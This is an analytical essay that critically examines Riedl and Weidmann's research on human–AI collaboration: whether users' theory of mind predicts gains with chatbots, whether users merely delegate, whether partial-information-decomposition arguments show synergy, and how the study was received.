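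Theory of mind usually means reasoning about the mental states of others, but the finding doesn't require users to believe that the chatbot has a mind, because what helps is predicting accurately how it will respond. When a user thinks "it doesn't know what the question is", this can mean that the question isn't in the text the chatbot has received. Similarly, people say that a satnav "thinks" they are on the motorway, and correct for its error, without supposing that it has thoughts.

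Treating the chatbot as a person could lead to worse predictions. A human helper in the same room could see the question on the screen, and one who could explain college physics would rarely get simple arithmetic wrong. A user who expects the same of a chatbot will leave the question out of the prompt or fail to check the arithmetic.

Successful users may be good at understanding other people and apply the same skill to chatbots, as Riedl believes, or they may just know how chatbots work. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* cites research that treats knowledge about AI as a distinct dimension that develops alongside knowledge of the task. Both kinds of user would type out the question and double-check the answer, so their messages could look identical. Giving the same people a test of social perceptiveness and a quiz on what chatbots can and can't do would help separate the two explanations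 by showing which score better predicts success with AI.

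## Whether the AI is a teammate, and how the work was received

### The case for calling it teamwork

Riedl and Weidmann describe a person using a chatbot as a "human-AI team". Neither the person's solo ability nor the AI's solo accuracy is enough to predict how well the two do together. Perspective-taking seems to help, and it also helps human teams. Riedl goes further in an interview with Northeastern University, suggesting that some people are good at collaborating whether their partner is a human or an AI.

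Someone could accept the findings and still doubt that "team" is the right word. People who are good at finding books in a library think about how the librarians would have filed them, but we wouldn't call the catalogue their teammate. The more serious objection is that users may contribute very little.

### Are users just delegating?

Delegation means the user adopts the AI's answer and adds nothing to it. A large gain over working alone does not rule out delegation. ChatBench participants who worked with GPT-4o averaged 58% on their own, and GPT-4o alone scored 87% when it could answer in free text. A participant with an average solo score who copied all its answers would therefore have gained 29 points, the same gain Riedl and Weidmann estimate for GPT-4o.

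Earlier experiments also give reasons for doubt. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 74 studies, whose tasks included classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but not when the AI was better. MIT Sloan quotes Malone as explaining that a person who is better at the task "is probably better than AI at knowing when to trust the AI".

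ChatBench fits this pattern, since people came closer to strict synergy with Llama than with the much stronger GPT-4o. This doesn't contradict Riedl and Weidmann's result, which is about the gain over working alone.

A user working with an AI can do better than either would alone only by knowing which of them to trust on a particular question. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* cites a mathematical result that this strict synergy is generally impossible if the rule for combining answers considers only each partner's overall accuracy. For example, a user who knows only that GPT-4o is usually right should always accept its answer, and will then do exactly as well as GPT-4o.

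People may need practice to do better than that. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same 74 studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (previously titled *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*). The typical study had one session, no practice and a median of 30 trials. Only 10 studies told participants the right answers.

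The table shows their estimates from the August 2026 version, with 95% intervals. Each estimate is the pair's performance minus the better partner's, in standard deviations, so a positive number means strict synergy.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

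The clearest result is that when people got explanations but no feedback, they did worse with the AI than the better of the two did alone. The positive estimate for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 of the 370 results, and its interval includes zero. No study randomly assigned feedback, so studies that gave it may also have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked a dozen other study characteristics and found that the direction of the effects stayed the same, but they still call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

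The negative result is discouraging for chatbots, which explain nearly everything and often sound convincing when they are wrong. Stefan Herzog, one of the researchers, points out in Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) that a chatbot's answers "do not constitute independent feedback". ChatBench participants also worked on only nine questions with the AI, which gave them little time to learn when to trust it.

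### Gains on questions the AI could not solve

Riedl and Rosas reply to the delegation objection by looking at questions the AI could not solve alone. Users still improved on these questions, by 0.80 (interval 0.59 to 1.01), which they could not have done by only copying the AI's wrong answers. If the 0.80 is in log-odds, it would raise a 25% chance of answering correctly to 43%.

Riedl and Weidmann also compare users with one another. People who gained more on questions the AI could solve also tended to gain more on questions it couldn't, with a correlation of 0.80 (interval 0.53 to 0.96). If some users had copied more than others, the copiers should have gained more on the first kind of question and less on the second.

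This is good evidence against pure delegation if the AI really could not solve those questions, but Riedl and Rosas do not say how they identified them. The solo scores reported for the study match the letter-only tests, although the chatbot in the experiment could write out its reasoning. GPT-4o got 29% of questions wrong when it could give only a letter and 13% wrong in free text, so writing out its reasoning let it solve more than half of its "unsolvable" questions. For Llama, errors fell from 61% to 36%. If Riedl and Weidmann used the letter-only scores to classify questions, users could have improved on many of the "unsolvable" ones by copying the chatbot's answers.

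The 50 free-text answers that Chang and colleagues collected from each model on every question could be used to check this. If all 50 were wrong, the model's true accuracy on that question is probably below 6%, so a gain of much more than 6 points on such questions couldn't come from copying an answer the AI would have given anyway. Repeating the analysis on only these questions would make the reply much stronger.

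The correlation has its own problem, because both gains are measured against the same estimate of a person's solo ability. Bad luck on the solo questions makes a person's gains look too large on both sets, and good luck makes them look too small. This alone would create a positive correlation, and with so few solo answers per person, the statistical model may only partly correct for it.

### Does the information come from both together?

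Riedl and Rosas also make a more ambitious argument, using partial information decomposition. This method splits the information two sources provide about an outcome into four parts: what is available only from the first, only from the second, from either one, and only from the two combined. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and the outcome is whether the coins match. Seeing one coin gives you no information about the outcome, but seeing both settles it, so all the information is joint.

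Most cases are mixed. Suppose a user types a sum correctly half the time, a calculator with a loose battery works half the time, and the answer is right only when both happen. Knowing whether each happened settles whether the answer is right, which gives 0.81 bits of information. (One bit is the information in a fair coin toss.) Knowing only one of them gives 0.31 bits. Under the measure Riedl and Rosas apply to human–AI pairs, 0.31 bits count as shared and 0.50 as joint. Under a different measure in their appendix, the joint part is only 0.31 bits, so the amount of synergy depends on the definition.

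For a person and an AI, the decomposition is

I(H, A; Y) = Un(H) + Un(A) + Red(H, A; Y) + Syn(H, A; Y)

Here Y is whether the final answer is correct, and H and A are the contributions of the human and the AI. The terms on the right are the information unique to the human, the information unique to the AI, the shared (redundant) information and the joint (synergistic) information. Riedl and Rosas try to show that the first three can't account for the result:

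1. On questions the AI could not solve alone, A has almost no information about the outcome, so Un(A) is close to zero.
2. Shared information can't exceed what either source has separately, so Red is also close to zero.
3. People improve on questions they could not solve alone either, so Un(H) can't explain the improvement.
4. What remains must be Syn.

The first step proves too much. If A means whether the AI gets the question right alone, it is always "wrong" on these questions, and something that never changes carries no information, either separately or jointly. What A adds once H is known is

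I(A; Y | H) = Un(A) + Syn(H, A; Y)

When A is constant, the left side is zero, so Syn must be zero too. For example, if the calculator's battery never fails, whether the answer is right depends only on what the user types, and no joint information is left.

A could instead mean whether the person has the AI, which does vary. But then the average improvement is information from A alone, since knowing that someone has a chatbot is enough to know that they are more likely to be right. An average improvement of 0.80 would not show that any of that information is joint.

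The argument works better if A means what the AI wrote in the conversation. This varies even on questions the AI always fails alone, because a user's hint might lead it to the right answer. But then the first step no longer holds, since a reply containing the right answer predicts that the user will submit it. Researchers would have to use the conversations to measure the AI's separate information. They could predict whether each final answer was correct from the person's solo answer, from the AI's replies, and from both together. Under Riedl and Rosas's measure, the joint part is how much using both improves on the better single prediction.

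Even this method would miss some teamwork. If the user supplies the crucial hint and the AI then writes the correct answer, the method might give the AI all the credit.

Riedl and Rosas also count it as synergy when a conversation draws out knowledge the person already had. That is reasonable if the AI said something that helped. But people sometimes solve a problem just by writing it down, in which case GPT-4o's reply added nothing. Researchers could measure how often this happens by adding a control group that typed each question and got no reply.

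In a footnote, Riedl and Rosas report that version 4 of the preprint also contains a formal decomposition, which finds a credibly positive joint part. They don't give its size or say how the AI's contribution was defined, and the result depends on that definition. In their guidelines, they warn that errors add up in such estimates and that simple methods exaggerate synergy, so researchers should compare the estimate with one from shuffled data. A positive result that passed that check would be better evidence than the four steps above.

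### Only the human adapts

Riedl and Rosas caution that in these data "only the human adapts". They attribute the synergy to a stable skill of the user's, which includes knowing when to delegate, when to question the AI and how far to rely on it. If the AI had also adapted to the user, they would expect extra variation from question to question, but they found less than their model predicted. However, each person worked with only one AI, so they can't isolate effects specific to a pairing, and this is weak evidence that such effects were absent.

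A chatbot responds to what people write, such as a request for a simpler explanation. A good human teammate also notices confusion that nobody has mentioned and remembers what went wrong last time. In Northeastern Global News' *Who gets credit when AI joins the team?* (2026), Riedl says AI tends to "smooth over frictions" when it combines people's ideas, whereas a human would push back.

"Teammate" is therefore a better description of how a successful user treats the AI than of what the AI does. The advice to explain the problem and check the reply is sound whether or not the AI is a teammate.

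### What "teammate" means elsewhere

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, uses the word "teammate" differently. In the experiment, 791 professionals spent a day developing products for real business needs. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did work of about the same quality as pairs without it. Technical and commercial staff usually favoured different kinds of solution, but with AI both groups produced more balanced ones. People using AI also reported more positive emotions.

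Here the AI is a teammate in the sense that it can replace some of what a colleague provides. The result is impressive because the work was real and the participants were experienced. But the experiment didn't test the AI working alone, so it can't show whether the people and the AI achieved strict synergy or how much the people delegated. The published paper says AI reproduces "some of the benefits" of human collaboration. Fortune (2025), reporting on the earlier version with 776 professionals, went further, describing AI as "becoming a genuine teammate".

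Much of the disagreement comes from asking several questions at once. RC Trust's *Tool or Team-Mate?* (2026) describes a conceptual paper in which ten researchers separate what an AI does, how people experience it, and what role it should have. Riedl and Weidmann's evidence is about the first two. It doesn't address who should answer for a mistake in, say, a bridge design, and a chatbot can't take that responsibility even if it explains physics well.

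### Do the results apply to today's AI?

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B are now far behind the best models. In 2026, AI disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which had stumped mathematicians for decades. An AI that can do that should rarely fail ChatBench's mathematics questions.

A much more accurate AI would change what the experiment measures. Suppose the AI gets 98% of the questions right. Someone who scores 58% alone can gain 40 points by copying it, but no pair can beat the AI by more than 2 points. People would gain more over working alone, but there would be almost no room for strict synergy. The AI would also miss so few questions that Riedl and Rosas would need harder ones to repeat their test. Collaborative ability (κ) on the current questions would mostly reflect whether people were willing to ask the AI and accept its answer.

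Some of the mistakes that counted as poor theory of mind would also matter less. ChatBench participants couldn't paste in the question, but many people can now send a screenshot of it and write "answer this question".

Theory of mind could still matter a lot on longer tasks. An AI agent that spends hours writing a report can't account for a reader's dislike of jargon or yesterday's budget change unless someone tells it or gives it access to the information. But a good agent might ask, which would make it less important for the user to anticipate what it needs. Working with a chatbot may also have become less one-sided, since Riedl describes it as a "multi-day conversation built on memories that the chatbot forms".

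So the size of the gains probably doesn't carry over, and it's unclear whether theory of mind still predicts them. A useful study would give people long tasks with requirements that only they know, and randomly assign them either an agent that asks questions or one that doesn't.

### How the work was received

According to Envisioning, Riedl and Weidmann submitted the paper to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas cited the paper as a preprint but cited Riedl's study of groups of AI agents as an ICLR 2026 paper. This suggests that the conference rejected the human–AI paper or that Riedl and Weidmann withdrew it.

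Other researchers have started to cite the study. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* accepts its finding about theory of mind, and a revised version of *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) cites the study. Outside academia, Riedl's press page at Northeastern Global News lists the article "What Are AI Skills? The $97 Billion Question", which suggests that the study may answer that question.

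Riedl told Northeastern University, "There's no special AI skill," although he had just reported a separate ability to work with AI. He seems to mean that this ability differs from the ability to solve problems alone but is the same one that helps people work with each other. ChatBench can't test that, because its participants never worked with other people. The best support for this reading comes from Weidmann, Xu and Deming's leadership study.

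Northeastern's headline, *Want to get better at using AI? Try empathy*, goes further than the study in two ways. Empathy usually includes caring about or sharing someone's feelings, whereas the study's examples are mostly about what the chatbot knows and needs to be told. The headline also implies that people can improve their results by practising. That may be true, and it is encouraging that people got better replies when they did more perspective-taking than usual. But nobody in the study received any training, and Riedl and Rosas themselves note that theory of mind "is measured, not manipulated", so the study alone doesn't justify a company buying a training course.

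Consultants have been less careful in describing the work. *Your Smartest Employees Might Be Your Worst AI Collaborators* claims that the skill that made the difference "wasn't prompting ability", although Riedl told Northeastern that theory of mind helps by affecting how people write their prompts. Innovative Human Capital claims in the abstract of an article that the article "introduces a novel Bayesian Item Response Theory framework", but the framework, the 667 participants and the reported gains are all Riedl and Weidmann's.
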